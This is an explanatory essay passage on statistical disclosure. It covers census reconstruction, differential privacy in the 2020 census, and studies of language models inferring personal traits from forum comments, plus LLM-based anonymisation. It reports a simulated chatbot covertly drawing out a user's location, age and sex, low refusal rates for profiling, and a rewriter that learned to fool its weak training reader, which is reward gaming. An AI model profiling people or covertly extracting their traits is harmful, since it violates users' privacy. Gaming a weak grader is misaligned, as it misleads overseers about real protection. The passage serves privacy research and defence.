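Guessing that each resident of a block belongs to its majority race is always wrong for those who don't. Suppose a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident. Guessing that everyone is White would be right for nine people and wrong for the tenth. A reconstruction can also get the tenth person's race right, but only because that person's answers went into the tables.

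Abowd and colleagues use this difference to define a breach of confidentiality. The tables have disclosed someone's answers if a reader's conclusion about that person depends on them. A conclusion the reader could have drawn just as well without those answers is an ordinary statistical inference, even if the person dislikes it.

To study the people most exposed to this, the team chose those whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common on their block, who were the only resident there of their sex and age group, and whose block had only one reconstruction that fit the published tables. For this group, guessing was no longer nearly as accurate as using the reconstructed records.

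| Method of inferring race and ethnicity | Precision, commercial identities | Precision, census identities |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the most common on the block | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's population | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Use the reconstructed records | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Use the Bureau's swapped file | 96.4% | 95.6% |

These figures hold up against a proper baseline, but they cover far fewer people. Using the commercial databases, the reader correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of 560,000 people in this group, less than 1% of the original 68.5 million. With the census's own identities, the group had 3.4 million people. The reader linked 2.4 million of them to a record and was right about 2.3 million, a recall of 68%. Swapping seems to have protected many of the others, since the swapped file had no matching record for them either.

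The true number of people exposed is probably higher, because this test left out every block with more than one solution. About 24 million people who differed from the local majority lived in blocks with fewer than 100 residents. The reconstruction's precision for them was above 50%, at least 32 percentage points better than guessing in proportion.

The 95% precision applies only to people whose real answers differed from the majority's. A reader does not know who those people are and sees only whose reconstructed records differ. Some of those records belong to households that the Bureau swapped in, like the Asian household on Liberty Island. Because the Bureau preferred to swap unusual households, a reader should be less than 95% confident about an unusual record.

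### Can a reader tell which records are right?

Ruggles and Van Riper argued that an intruder would have no way of knowing which inferences were true. In a reply to a critic, Ruggles added that a private investigator would give up after discovering that most of the reconstructed data were wrong. The objection is reasonable for the full set of 308.7 million records, which vary in quality, but an intruder can ignore the doubtful ones. The blocks with a single solution are easy to identify from public data, and the records for those blocks are certain to match the swapped file.

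Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, developed a method that also works when many datasets fit the published statistics. Their program starts from random values and adjusts them until they agree with the statistics. As the blog *Ted is writing things* explains, repeating this shows which records to trust, because a record that appears in every run is much more likely to be real than one that appears in a tenth of them. Dick and colleagues found that ranking records by how often they appeared was reliable. Their attack also did significantly better than baselines that used only information about the general population from which the data came, so it was extracting information from the statistics.

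Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer, disclosure-control specialists to whom Abowd and colleagues also respond, argue that reconstruction is harder than the Bureau suggests and is different from re-identification. The distinction matters because a reconstructed record has no name and comes from the swapped file rather than the original answers. Abowd and colleagues did not try to undo the swaps, but for the most exposed group, about 95% of the links a reader made were still correct.

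Researchers also disagree about how much harm a successful attack would do. Ruggles and Van Riper note that the census asks only for basic facts, many of them available from voter registers or property records, and doubt that anyone would go to such trouble to get them. That argument is persuasive for most adults' race. Abowd and colleagues reply that commercial databases often lack such details about children, and that other 2010 tables could reveal same-sex couples or tenants who have more people living with them than their lease allows. But their attack did not reconstruct households, so it did not test how well a reader could infer those facts.

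### What had changed since 2010

The Bureau's forecast was wrong mainly because it had treated counts and records as different kinds of release, and much less because technology had improved. Computers and solvers did improve greatly in the decade after the census, which made it practical to reconstruct records for the whole country. But a reader interested in one small block never needed much computing power, and rearranging the table that Ruggles and Van Riper describe takes no solver. Dinur and Nissim had published their theorem seven years before the census. The commercial databases in the test were also from around 2010, so the reader had no advantage from later data.

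The 2010 tables are still public, and better outside data have since made them more dangerous. Abowd and colleagues report that commercial data from around 2020 are much more accurate than those from 2010. In their test, replacing the commercial databases with the census's own identities, which are better than any commercial database, raised correct inferences about the most exposed group from 560,000 to 2.3 million.

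More swapping would not have solved the problem. When Abowd and colleagues tried swapping half of all households, 76 to 78% of the inferences a reader attempted about the most exposed group were still correct. The resulting statistics were also far less accurate on most measures than those from the method the Bureau chose for 2020, which added random noise to the counts. Returning to the 1980 census's rules for withholding small counts would have removed up to 88% of the block tables that states use to draw electoral districts.

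## The 2020 US census: added noise with a guarantee against any reader

In 2017 the Census Bureau decided that its older methods would not protect the 2020 census from known attacks, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*. It stopped swapping households and added random noise to its counts. The noise had to satisfy differential privacy, a definition that Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues had published in 2006. The first tables made this way, which states use to draw electoral districts, came out in August 2021.

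### Adding noise to one count

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of Jessie, a 52-year-old woman. Suppose an area has 523 women of that age, including her. If her census form had given a different age, the count would be 522. A reader who knows the age and sex of everyone else in the area can therefore tell from an exact count whether Jessie is 52.

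To prevent this, a program can draw a random whole number k, positive or negative, and add it to the count. One suitable rule for the draw is

P(k) = c × e^(−ε|k|)

P(k) is the chance of drawing k, and |k| is k without its sign. The constant e is about 2.718, and c is the number that makes the chances add up to 1. The guardian chooses epsilon (ε). With ε = 1, the program adds nothing 46% of the time, and each step further from zero is 2.72 times less likely than the last.

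| Published count | Chance if the true count is 523 | Chance if the true count is 522 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 521 | 6.3% | 17.0% | 0.37 |
| 522 | 17.0% | 46.2% | 0.37 |
| 523 | 46.2% | 17.0% | 2.72 |
| 524 | 17.0% | 6.3% | 2.72 |

Whatever number the Bureau publishes, it is at most 2.72 times as likely with Jessie's real record as with the altered one, and at least 1/2.72 times as likely. Differential privacy requires a limit of this kind for everyone in the data. A method M is ε-differentially private if

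P(M(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₂) ∈ S)

for every pair of datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs. S might be "any published count above 522". The probability P comes only from the random draws inside M, and the data are treated as fixed. If ε is 0, the output is equally likely whatever a person's record contains, as with the standard notice that head office could have sent in place of every safety memo. A small ε protects people better but makes the counts less accurate. The typical error (standard deviation) in Jessie's count is about 1.4 at ε = 1 and about 14 at ε = 0.1. An error of 14 hardly matters for a city, but makes the count for a block of ten people useless.

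This method takes only a few lines of code. The program needs no information about voter lists, commercial databases or Jessie's neighbours, and it does not have to predict how a reader will reason. The limit comes from the random draw, so it holds against a reader with unlimited intelligence and computing power, even one who has the program's source code. By contrast, the Bureau had to hide its swapping rate in 2010, and the minimality attack worked because readers knew how the anonymisation software made its choices. With differential privacy, a very simple guardian can set a limit that a far more capable reader cannot break, provided that the code has no mistakes and the random numbers are secret and unpredictable.

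### Later analysis and repeated releases

Nothing a reader does with the published count can weaken the limit. Suppose the reader uses some procedure to draw conclusions from the count, and let S be the set of counts that would lead to the conclusion "Jessie is 52". The chance of reaching that conclusion is the chance that the published count falls in S, and the definition already limits how much Jessie's record can change that chance. The procedure could include a web search or a language model that nobody has built yet. For the same reason, if the noise turns a count of 1 into −2, the Bureau can publish 0 without any loss of privacy.

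A second release from the same data weakens the protection, but by a known amount. When the random draws are independent, the ratios multiply, and e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the epsilons add up. If the Bureau published Jessie's count 100 times with fresh noise at ε = 1, the total ε would be 100, and a reader who averaged the published counts would almost always get 523. A guardian therefore sets a total, called a privacy-loss budget, and divides it among its tables.

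The values of ε also add up across organisations. If the two hospitals that Alice visited in Ganta and colleagues' example had each used differential privacy at ε = 0.5, her total would have been at most 1, even if neither hospital knew about the other. But nobody could stop a third hospital from raising that total.

### What a given ε means for a reader's beliefs

Suppose a reader knows every record except Jessie's and thinks there is a 1% chance that she has some trait, or odds of 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies those odds by the chance of the published result if she has the trait, divided by its chance if she doesn't. That ratio is at most e^ε. With ε = 1, the odds rise to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%.

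| ε | Odds grow at most by a factor of | Highest probability after starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.6% |
| 19.61 | 330 million | over 99.9999% |

The last row uses the figure that people usually quote for the 2020 redistricting data, the sum of 17.14 for the tables about people and 2.47 for those about housing. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the same release with a different measure, ρ (rho), and gives a total of 2.63. That total converts to an ε of about 18.2. Either figure alone guarantees almost no protection, since even at an ε of 18.2 the odds could grow 80 million times.

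The Bureau's staff reply that a single ε is a poor summary of their method. The 2020 noise follows a bell curve, so the ratio has no fixed maximum and is usually moderate but very rarely enormous. The Bureau therefore quoted an ε that the method would exceed with a probability δ (delta) of at most one in ten billion. The conversion formula is ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), so allowing exceptions one time in a hundred would lower ε from 18.2 to 9.6.

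With ordinary bell-curve noise at ρ = 2.63, the odds a reader gives the truth would typically grow about 14 times, even if the reader knows all the other records, raising a 1% belief to about 12%. In one case in a hundred, the odds would grow more than 2,800 times, and a reader starting from that same 1% would become at least 96% sure. The typical protection is far better than one would expect from the headline number, but one-in-a-hundred exceptions still matter in a country of 331 million people.

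The total also covers every question a reader might ask about a person, but most questions involve only part of it. If a reader wants to know which of two neighbouring blocks Jessie lives in, the county and state tables don't help, because she adds one to those counts either way. Kifer and colleagues therefore prefer to state the protection separately for each kind of inference.

This is a good reason not to read 19.61 as a forecast of harm, but it does not make the Bureau's choice cautious. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues explain that the committee in charge generally set a minimum accuracy and then looked for the smallest privacy loss that would achieve it. The redistricting data were also only the first 2020 release to use the method, and each later release added to the total privacy loss.

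### How the top-down algorithm works

Adding noise to every block and then summing the blocks would give poor totals for large areas. With a typical error of 1.4 per block, a county of 10,000 blocks would be off by about 140. The Bureau's program, called the TopDown Algorithm, adds noise separately at each geographic level and works downwards:

1. It counts the people in each combination of race, ethnicity, voting age and type of housing. There are 2,016 combinations, and with nearly 5.9 million blocks this makes almost 12 billion counts.
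2. It adds noise to these counts and to various subtotals for the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks.
3. It finds a national table of whole numbers, none of them negative, that fits the noisy national counts closely. It then does the same for the states, making them add up to the nation, and continues down to the blocks.
4. It turns the block tables into a list of artificial records, one for each person counted, from which the Bureau's older software produces the published tables.

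The Bureau kept the total populations of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico exact. State populations determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. The Bureau also kept exact the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and student halls. It already shares counts of addresses with local governments, so it treated the housing figures as public. It did add noise to the number of people living at those addresses.

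The formal guarantee does not cover the exact totals. Publishing a number without noise amounts to an infinite ε for that number, and the Bureau left these totals out of the 2.63. In practice, a state's population reveals very little about any one resident, but because the third step uses exact figures from the confidential data, it is no longer purely later processing. *Confidentiality Protection* and the other Bureau papers describe the noise precisely, but *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of how the algorithm affects redistricting, calls its overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood".

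### Complaints about accuracy

Much of the inaccuracy comes from the ban on negative counts. Noise alone is as likely to lower a count as to raise it, but at least 97% of the 12 billion counts are zero, and these can only go up. If a program added noise at ε = 1 to a true zero and changed any negative result to zero, the count would rise by 0.43 on average. The totals from higher levels keep these errors from accumulating, but only by lowering the counts of larger groups. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues call controlling these errors their hardest problem.

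Users of the data also compete for accuracy. People who draw electoral districts need good counts by race and voting age for small areas whose boundaries are not yet fixed. Demographers who estimate each county's population between censuses need detailed ages. Giving one group more of the budget leaves less for the other.

The earlier methods also introduced errors, but users could not measure them. Kifer and colleagues cite researchers who found errors of up to 15% in figures for people over 65 from the 2000 census and two other surveys. Those researchers blamed mistakes in how the Bureau had protected the data. With differential privacy, the Bureau can publish its code and the size of the noise, so outsiders can look for mistakes and allow for the uncertainty.

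Alabama sued over the noise in 2021, and a three-judge court refused to block it. In September 2025 a Florida congressman and two Republican student and youth groups challenged both the noise and imputation, the Bureau's practice of statistically filling in missing people. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, judges dismissed the case in February 2026 because it came too late, and dismissed a revised version in July because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. The plaintiffs have appealed to the Supreme Court. The appeal may not settle anything about the noise, since the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* presents the dispute as one about imputation and timing. The noise also cannot have deprived Florida of a House seat, because the state totals were exact.

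### The ban on noise for 2030

On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned "noise infusion" from all new statistics produced by the department's Census Bureau, as critics of the noise had wanted. Under the order, the Bureau should prefer coarsening (rounding figures or grouping them) and withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping, so the Bureau can't return to its 2010 method either. The published 2020 tables stay as they are.

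Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that Bureau leaders defended the order at a conference in August. The leaders argued that noise is hard to explain to users and that the balance between accuracy and confidentiality is a policy choice. Statisticians in the audience replied that experts should choose the method, even if politicians may choose the balance. The Bureau's acting director also said that the law still forbids any release that permits re-identification, including by reconstruction. Together with the ban, this requirement leaves the Bureau little choice but to publish less detail. The last redistricting data without noise or swapping, from 1980, had less detail on race, no voting-age population, and block figures for only some areas.

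Withholding figures also makes the Bureau depend again on forecasts of what readers will know. Suppose three blocks have 20 Asian residents in total. The Bureau publishes that total and the first block's count of 14, but withholds the other two counts. Readers can work out that the other two blocks have six Asian residents between them. A resident of the second block who knows that five live there can infer that the third has one. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues warn that one such fact can let readers work out an arbitrarily large share of the withheld figures, and that the fact may become public years later.

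The Bureau may still publish random samples of records, because sampling leaves each record unaltered. Kifer and colleagues show that sampling is no substitute for added noise. If an agency publishes a tenth of its records unchanged, each person has a 90% chance of complete protection and a 10% chance of none.

Much about the 2030 census is still undecided. The Bureau had planned it assuming it would use noise, and now expects to release trial data for public comment in mid-2027. Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* reports that the administration has also proposed dropping the questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Jarosz and colleagues found that leaked planning documents cite the ban on noise as a reason for dropping them. Hardy (2026) reports in *Counted* that in October 2026 the White House budget office was reviewing changes to the census,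 including to its questions on race, with public comments due by October 13.

### What differential privacy does not prevent

Differential privacy limits what readers learn about a person from her own record, but not what they learn about her from everyone else's. Kifer and colleagues give the example of a 1952–1972 study that established that smoking causes cancer. An insurer can use the result to charge a smoker born in 1985 more, although the study could not have included him. Preventing such inferences would mean preventing researchers from learning anything from the study.

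Dwork and Naor's impossibility theorem shows that every useful release has this problem. The proof works like the earlier example of the woman's height, but with a code. Suppose a release answers four yes-or-no questions about a population, and nobody could have guessed the answers. In binary, they are 0110. Someone who knows a woman's diagnosis writes it as a four-digit code, 1011, flips each digit that lines up with a 1 in the release, and publishes the result, 1101.

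Someone who has only 1101 learns nothing about the diagnosis, since any diagnosis could have produced it. A reader who also has the release can flip the same digits back and recover 1011. Dwork and Naor use standard cryptographic tools to extend this to facts that are only partly unpredictable and to releases that contain some errors, so adding noise does not help as long as the release remains useful. They concede that a reader who has exactly the right coded message is "arguably contrived". But the height example needs no code, and they note that a version of the result threatens even people who are not in the database.

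Related records cause a more practical problem. In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, who both later worked on the census algorithm, described a family of ten exposed to a disease so contagious that either all of them have it or none do. Suppose a health agency publishes the number of cases at their address with noise at ε = 1. A result of 10 is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely if the whole family is ill as if none of them are. A reader who thought there was a 1% chance that Bob, one of the ten, was ill would now be 99.6% sure. Removing Bob's record would hardly help him, because the reader could still infer his illness from the other nine.

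The table of beliefs above therefore applies only if the reader already knows everyone else's record, or sees no connection between those records and Jessie's. For other readers, the guarantee limits the difference between what they can infer from the release and what they could have inferred if her record had been different. The agency could protect Bob's family as a unit by setting ε to 0.1, which keeps the total for ten people at 1 but makes the noise about ten times larger. But it would have to know which people's records are related, so it would again have to predict what a reader could infer.

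### Why the method is hard to apply to text

A census has one record for each person, so "differ in one person's record" has a clear meaning, but text has no such unit. For the safety memo about the ferry and the flood, a guardian could define a record as a word, a sentence, the whole memo, everything the author has ever written, or everything anyone has written about the plant. Each choice gives a different guarantee, and the narrower guarantees are easy to meet without protecting the secret.

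If the unit is a single word, the guarantee limits what a reader learns from "ferry" alone or "flood" alone, but the secret depends on the two together. With ε = 1 for each word, fifteen words that hint at the same plant have a combined ε of 15. Other people's writing causes the same problem as Bob's family, because protecting the author's words does not hide the flood if three colleagues mention it in their own emails.

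If the unit is the whole memo, the guarantee is strong enough but prevents the guardian from publishing anything useful. The guardian would have to be almost as likely to publish any given text if the original memo had been about a broken lift at another plant. At ε = 1, a reader who thought the two memos equally likely could become at most 73% sure which one the guardian had started with. Head office would then be unable to tell what had gone wrong. Census tables avoid this conflict because their users want to know about groups, which one person barely affects, while a memo's users want to know what that particular memo says.

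Adding noise word by word does not solve the problem. Suppose a program keeps some words and replaces the rest with random choices from a vocabulary of 50,000. With ε = 1 per word, it could keep only about one word in 18,000. To keep half the words, it would need an ε of about 10.8 per word, or more than 2,000 for a 200-word memo. The memo would still be unreadable, and the limit on what a reader could learn from it would be meaningless. The program can preserve more of the meaning by favouring similar words, but then "ferry" may become "boat", which gives the reader much the same clue.

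Differential privacy is easier to apply to large collections of text. A company with 5,000 safety memos could publish a noisy count of how many mention flooding, treating all the memos by one author as a single record. Head office could use the count to see how common floods are without learning much about any one author, but engineers could not use it to work out which equipment to replace.

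## Forum comments: inferring personal traits, and rewriting text to prevent it

Differential privacy rarely suits a single piece of prose, so people who post under a pseudonym still have to predict what readers could infer from what they write. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) measured how much language models could infer from comments on Reddit, a discussion site where users usually write under pseudonyms. They used 5,814 comments that 520 users had posted between 2012 and early 2016. These users were the guardians, since each had decided what to mention and what to leave out.

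The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the comments and labelling what they could work out about each writer's age, sex, location, birthplace, relationship status, education, occupation and income. They then asked nine language models to infer the same traits from the comments. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, matching 85.5% of the 1,066 labels that the researchers were reasonably sure of. With three guesses per trait, it matched 95.2%. The researchers had seen which forum each comment came from and could search the web, while GPT-4 had only the text. They estimate that the models were 240 times faster than people, at a hundredth of the cost.

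Some commenters stated the trait outright, but others gave it away through a detail that seemed harmless. In an invented example modelled on the real comments, a commuter complains about an intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are particularly common. The commuter doesn't name a place, and someone who makes hook turns every day may not realise they are unusual elsewhere.

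### What a small model would have missed

Smaller models inferred much less. The version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) matched 51% of the labels, and the version with 70 billion matched 66%.

Suppose the users had asked the 7-billion version to check their comments and had then removed every clue behind its correct guesses. GPT-4 guessed about 370 more traits correctly than the small model did, so the check would have missed at least two-fifths of the traits GPT-4 could infer. The true share is probably higher, because some of the small model's correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which don't help identify the clues to remove. About a quarter of the labels, for example, concerned sex, which random guessing gets right half the time.

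The test also leaves out any trait that a model could infer but the researchers could not, because its answers are the ones they had worked out themselves. It can show that GPT-4 came close to a careful human reader with a search engine, but not how much a better reader would learn.

Progress since GPT-4 is hard to measure on this task, partly because the researchers kept the real comments private and most later work uses synthetic ones. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the much newer DeepSeek-V3.2 inferred 65.0% and 60.7% of the traits in two synthetic collections. The texts are different, so these figures do not mean that models have got worse. Scoring also affects the results. *Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports only 44.4% for a close relative of the same model on texts from one of those collections.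 Newer models do far better than older ones at naming a person, where the right answer does not depend on what a human reader noticed, as Wen and Li's interview tests showed.

### Why deleting names and places was not enough

Staab and colleagues also ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool, Microsoft's Azure language service. They set it to replace names, places, organisations, events, dates, ages and other numbers with asterisks wherever its confidence in a detection was at least 40%. GPT-4 still inferred location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%, even though the tool had masked every place name it detected.

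The researchers rated how hard each trait was for a person to work out, and redaction helped most with the traits rated easiest. The table covers the five traits the tool could look for.

| Difficulty for a human reader | GPT-4 correct before redaction | GPT-4 correct after redaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

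At level 4, people usually had to look something up, such as a local drink or event, but did not have to reason much. Redaction worked fairly well there because the clue was often a name, which the tool could mask. At level 3, the clue was more often spread across several remarks, none of which the tool recognised as sensitive. The last row is weak evidence because its percentages represent nine and eight correct answers out of 13.

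The model providers' safeguards rarely prevented profiling. Meta's models never refused to profile a user, Anthropic's refused 2.8% of requests, and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter.

A reader that can talk to its target can draw out new clues. In 224 simulated conversations, GPT-4 played a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out the user's location, age and sex. Another copy of GPT-4 played the user, with instructions not to reveal them. The chatbot was right 59.2% of the time, so the simulated user gave away a good deal even though it was as capable as the chatbot. The evidence is weaker for sex, because the chatbot's 67.9% accuracy is only moderately better than chance. Real people may also be more or less careful than the simulated user.

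### Rewriting against a simulated reader

A model that can find the clues in a text can also help to remove them. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers*, turned this idea into a procedure called adversarial anonymisation, which works in a loop:

1. **Guess.** One model reads the text, guesses the writer's traits and explains which words led it to each guess.
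2. **Rewrite.** Another model, or a second copy of the same one, receives the text with those explanations. It removes or generalises the revealing words and leaves the rest alone.
3. **Repeat.** The guesser attacks the new version without seeing the old one, since a real reader would not have it either. The loop stops when the guesser can no longer infer any of the traits, or after a set number of rounds.

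*AgentStealth* (Shao, Pu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why one round may not be enough. In a synthetic comment, a school principal from Durban describes the joys of travelling with her husband. The guesser rates its certainty from 1 to 5.

| Whom the writer travels with | Guesser's best guess | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| "my husband" | Married | 5 |
| "a partner" | Married | 4 |
| "others" | In a relationship | 2 |

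"A partner" hides the husband's sex and avoids mentioning marriage, but the comment still describes a settled couple. Only the third version leaves the guesser with little evidence.

Staab and colleagues tried 13 models in this loop on 426 of the real Reddit profiles, and used GPT-4 as the final reader.

| Protection | Traits GPT-4 inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 86.7% |
| Azure redaction | 66.3% |
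| Three rounds with GPT-4 as guardian | 45.3% |
| Five rounds with GPT-4 as guardian | 41.6% |

The rewritten comments were also more useful than the redacted ones. In a study with 50 participants, people judged 93% of a sample of GPT-4's rewrites acceptable as replacements for the original, compared with 37% of Azure's redacted versions, whose asterisks made casual comments hard to read. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments without the guesser's explanations, five rounds protected the writers less than two rounds of the full loop.

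More capable guardians hid traits better. Performance rose with size across five Qwen models, from 4 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest Llama 3.1 model tested, with 70 billion parameters, nearly matched GPT-4. Staab and colleagues conclude that better models can offset the threat they create, because being able to infer a trait also helps a model hide it. That holds for a user whose guardian is as good as the reader's model, but it does not help anyone whose comments are already online or who can only run a small model.

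Much of what GPT-4 could still infer after the rewriting was coarse. After three rounds, it could name the writer's city in 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after Azure's redaction, but it could still name the country in 46.1%. Some correct guesses depended on stereotypes. GPT-4 might guess that someone discussing shades of lipstick was a woman even after the guardian had removed every direct reference to the writer's sex. Such a guess can be right without the writer having disclosed anything, just as a guess that a census respondent belongs to the majority race on their block can be right. The remaining 41.6% therefore overstates what the comments revealed by an unknown amount.

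The choice of final reader can push the figure the other way. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with weaker readers, GPT-3.5 or the 8-billion version of Llama 3.1, these clearly underestimated the leaks. Claude 3 Opus and the 70-billion Llama agreed with GPT-4 for four rounds, but by the fifth, GPT-4 was overestimating how well its own rewrites worked by about 4%. It seems to have concentrated on the clues it tended to notice itself. None of these readers was far more capable than GPT-4, and Staab and colleagues say the method offers no guarantee against one that is.

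The loop also treats every trait as something to hide, even when the writer wants to share it. Someone asking for advice about a divorce has to mention the marriage. Shen and colleagues therefore had the model identify a comment's purpose and keep the traits that serve it. They compared this method with the ordinary loop, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for the main experiments.

| | Traits inferred, first collection | Utility | Traits inferred, second collection | Utility |
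|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 65.0% | 1.00 | 60.7% | 1.00 |
| Ordinary loop | 36.5% | 0.79 | 33.4% | 0.72 |
| Loop that considers the writer's purpose | 35.3% | 0.92 | 41.0% | 0.92 |

Utility here combines readability, faithfulness to the original and overlap in wording. The gain in utility is large, but on the second collection it came with more exposed traits. The score does not distinguish traits the writer meant to reveal from the rest.

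### Small guardians that run on the user's computer

To have GPT-4 anonymise a comment, the user must first send the original to OpenAI. For medical notes or private messages, that may be the disclosure they want to avoid. Several groups have therefore tried to get the same protection from models with about 8 billion parameters, which can run on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card. These smaller models are less capable than many of the models that will read their output.

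Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a small Llama 3 model using a method they call SEAL. They ran the adversarial loop with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on comments by 275 invented people. The small model learned to imitate rewrites that improved on earlier ones, and then to prefer the better of two candidates. It also learned to guess traits and judge its own rewrites, so after training it could run the loop alone.

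The researchers tested the small model on 723 comments by 25 other invented people, and on 500 harder texts in which the clues are spread through the whole story instead of confined to a few words. After one round, it left fewer traits exposed than GPT-4o on the comments (39.1% against 43.4%) but more on the harder texts (60.9% against 56.8%). Further rounds brought it below those GPT-4o figures on both. The paper names GPT-4 in one place and GPT-4.1-mini in another as the model that tried to infer traits from the final text. Either is more capable than the small model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but neither is clearly better at inferring traits than GPT-4o, and the small model learned what to hide from GPT-4o's guesses.

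AgentStealth starts in a similar way, with DeepSeek-V3 as the teacher, then adds reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from a score. The small model scored well when a copy of itself could not recover the trait from its rewrite. After training, it hid 63.7% of traits on 200 synthetic samples, compared with 56.7% for the same model running the loop without training and 39.1% for Azure. Most of the improvement came from imitating DeepSeek-V3, which had already raised the figure to 62.6% before the reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues do not say which model tried to infer the traits in this test, so the result is poor evidence about whether the rewrites would hide them from a stronger model.

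Training did narrow one part of the capability gap. On unaltered comments, the small model's own guesses improved from about 50% correct to 65%, roughly level with DeepSeek-V3. A guardian that is weaker in general can therefore nearly match a large model at the inferences it was trained to make.

#### Clues that do not exist

A small model also flags clues that are not there. Duan and colleagues found that when an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama ran the loop, it kept rewriting harmless details until a lively comment had become a vague summary. Their method, RLAA, uses the same small model as an arbitrator between the guesser and the rewriter. The arbitrator rates the evidence for each guess, and the rewriter acts only on the guesses that pass. If none pass, the loop stops. RLAA relies on the assumption that checking a claimed clue is easier than finding one.

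Duan and colleagues tested the result with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a 685-billion-parameter model that was not used in the small model's rewriting. On synthetic Reddit conversations, the arbitrator raised utility from 0.73 to 0.88, while the share of traits exposed rose only from 19.5% to 21.3%. On 885 real posts about health conditions, it raised utility and lowered the share of traits exposed.

The arbitrator also makes mistakes. Three human annotators checked a sample of its decisions and found that it had dismissed 4.6% of the genuine leaks with Llama and 14.3% with a small Qwen model, though each rate is based on only a handful of missed leaks. More importantly, the arbitrator checks only the clues that the small guesser has found. If the guesser can't infer a location from a mention of hook turns, the arbitrator never gets that clue to check.

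#### Training against a copy of oneself

*GRASP* trained a small Llama 3.1 model to rewrite texts, with a frozen copy of the same model as the reader. The model produced eight versions of each text, and the copy tried to infer the writer's traits from each version. Versions scored well if they left the copy with few confident guesses and kept most of the meaning. The final tests compared GRASP with SEAL using GLM-5, a large model from 2026, and repeated the comparison using Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. None of the three was used in training, and GRASP balanced privacy and utility better than SEAL with each of them.

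One variation shows how a weak reader can mislead a guardian during training. When the rule penalised the guardian only for the copy's correct guesses, the guardian learned to keep a clue and reword it just enough to make the copy guess wrong. GLM-5 could still use some of the reworded clues, and inferred 43.0% of the traits in the hard texts, compared with 37.7% when the rule penalised every confident guess. The reworded texts also kept more of their meaning (a utility of 0.84 instead of 0.77), so some of the difference may reflect lighter editing.

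The table sets out the main results for all four methods. AgentStealth's figure is the share of traits it failed to hide.

| Method | Test texts | Final reader | Traits inferred before | Traits inferred after | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 723 synthetic comments | GPT-4 or GPT-4.1-mini | 62.5% | 26.3% | 0.86 |
| SEAL | 500 harder texts | GPT-4 or GPT-4.1-mini | 84.6% | 50.5% | 0.90 |
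| AgentStealth | 200 synthetic samples | Not named | Not given | 36.3% | 0.79 |
| RLAA | Synthetic conversations | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 44.4% | 21.3% | 0.88 |
| RLAA | Real health posts | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 49.4% | 11.4% | 0.86 |
| GRASP | The same 723 comments | GLM-5 | 62.0% | 26.0% | 0.82 |
| GRASP | The same 500 harder texts | GLM-5 | 78.1% | 37.9% | 0.78 |

RLAA and GRASP provide the better evidence because they tested a small guardian against much larger final readers that it had not encountered before. The guardian hid about half of the exposed traits in the synthetic texts and about three-quarters of those in the health posts. Users could hide more by running extra rounds. GRASP's most private versions left 19.5% of traits exposed in the ordinary comments and 33.2% in the hard texts, but utility fell to about 0.7.

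A newer reader is not always a harder test. GLM-5 inferred slightly fewer traits than SEAL's reader from the original comments, and clearly fewer from the original hard texts. When GLM-5 attacked SEAL's rewrites of the 723 comments, it recovered 26.2%, almost exactly what Kim and colleagues found. SEAL may have removed the clues, or GLM-5 may have had little room to do better, because the labels for these comments again record what human readers inferred.

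### A sentence that resisted rewriting

One comment in SEAL's test set reads "even vending machines are built into apartment walls here". Its invented author lives in Tokyo, and the sentence points to Japan because the country is well known for its vending machines. Azure changed nothing, since the sentence contains no name, date or place. Kim and colleagues also show the outputs from GPT-4o and SEAL.

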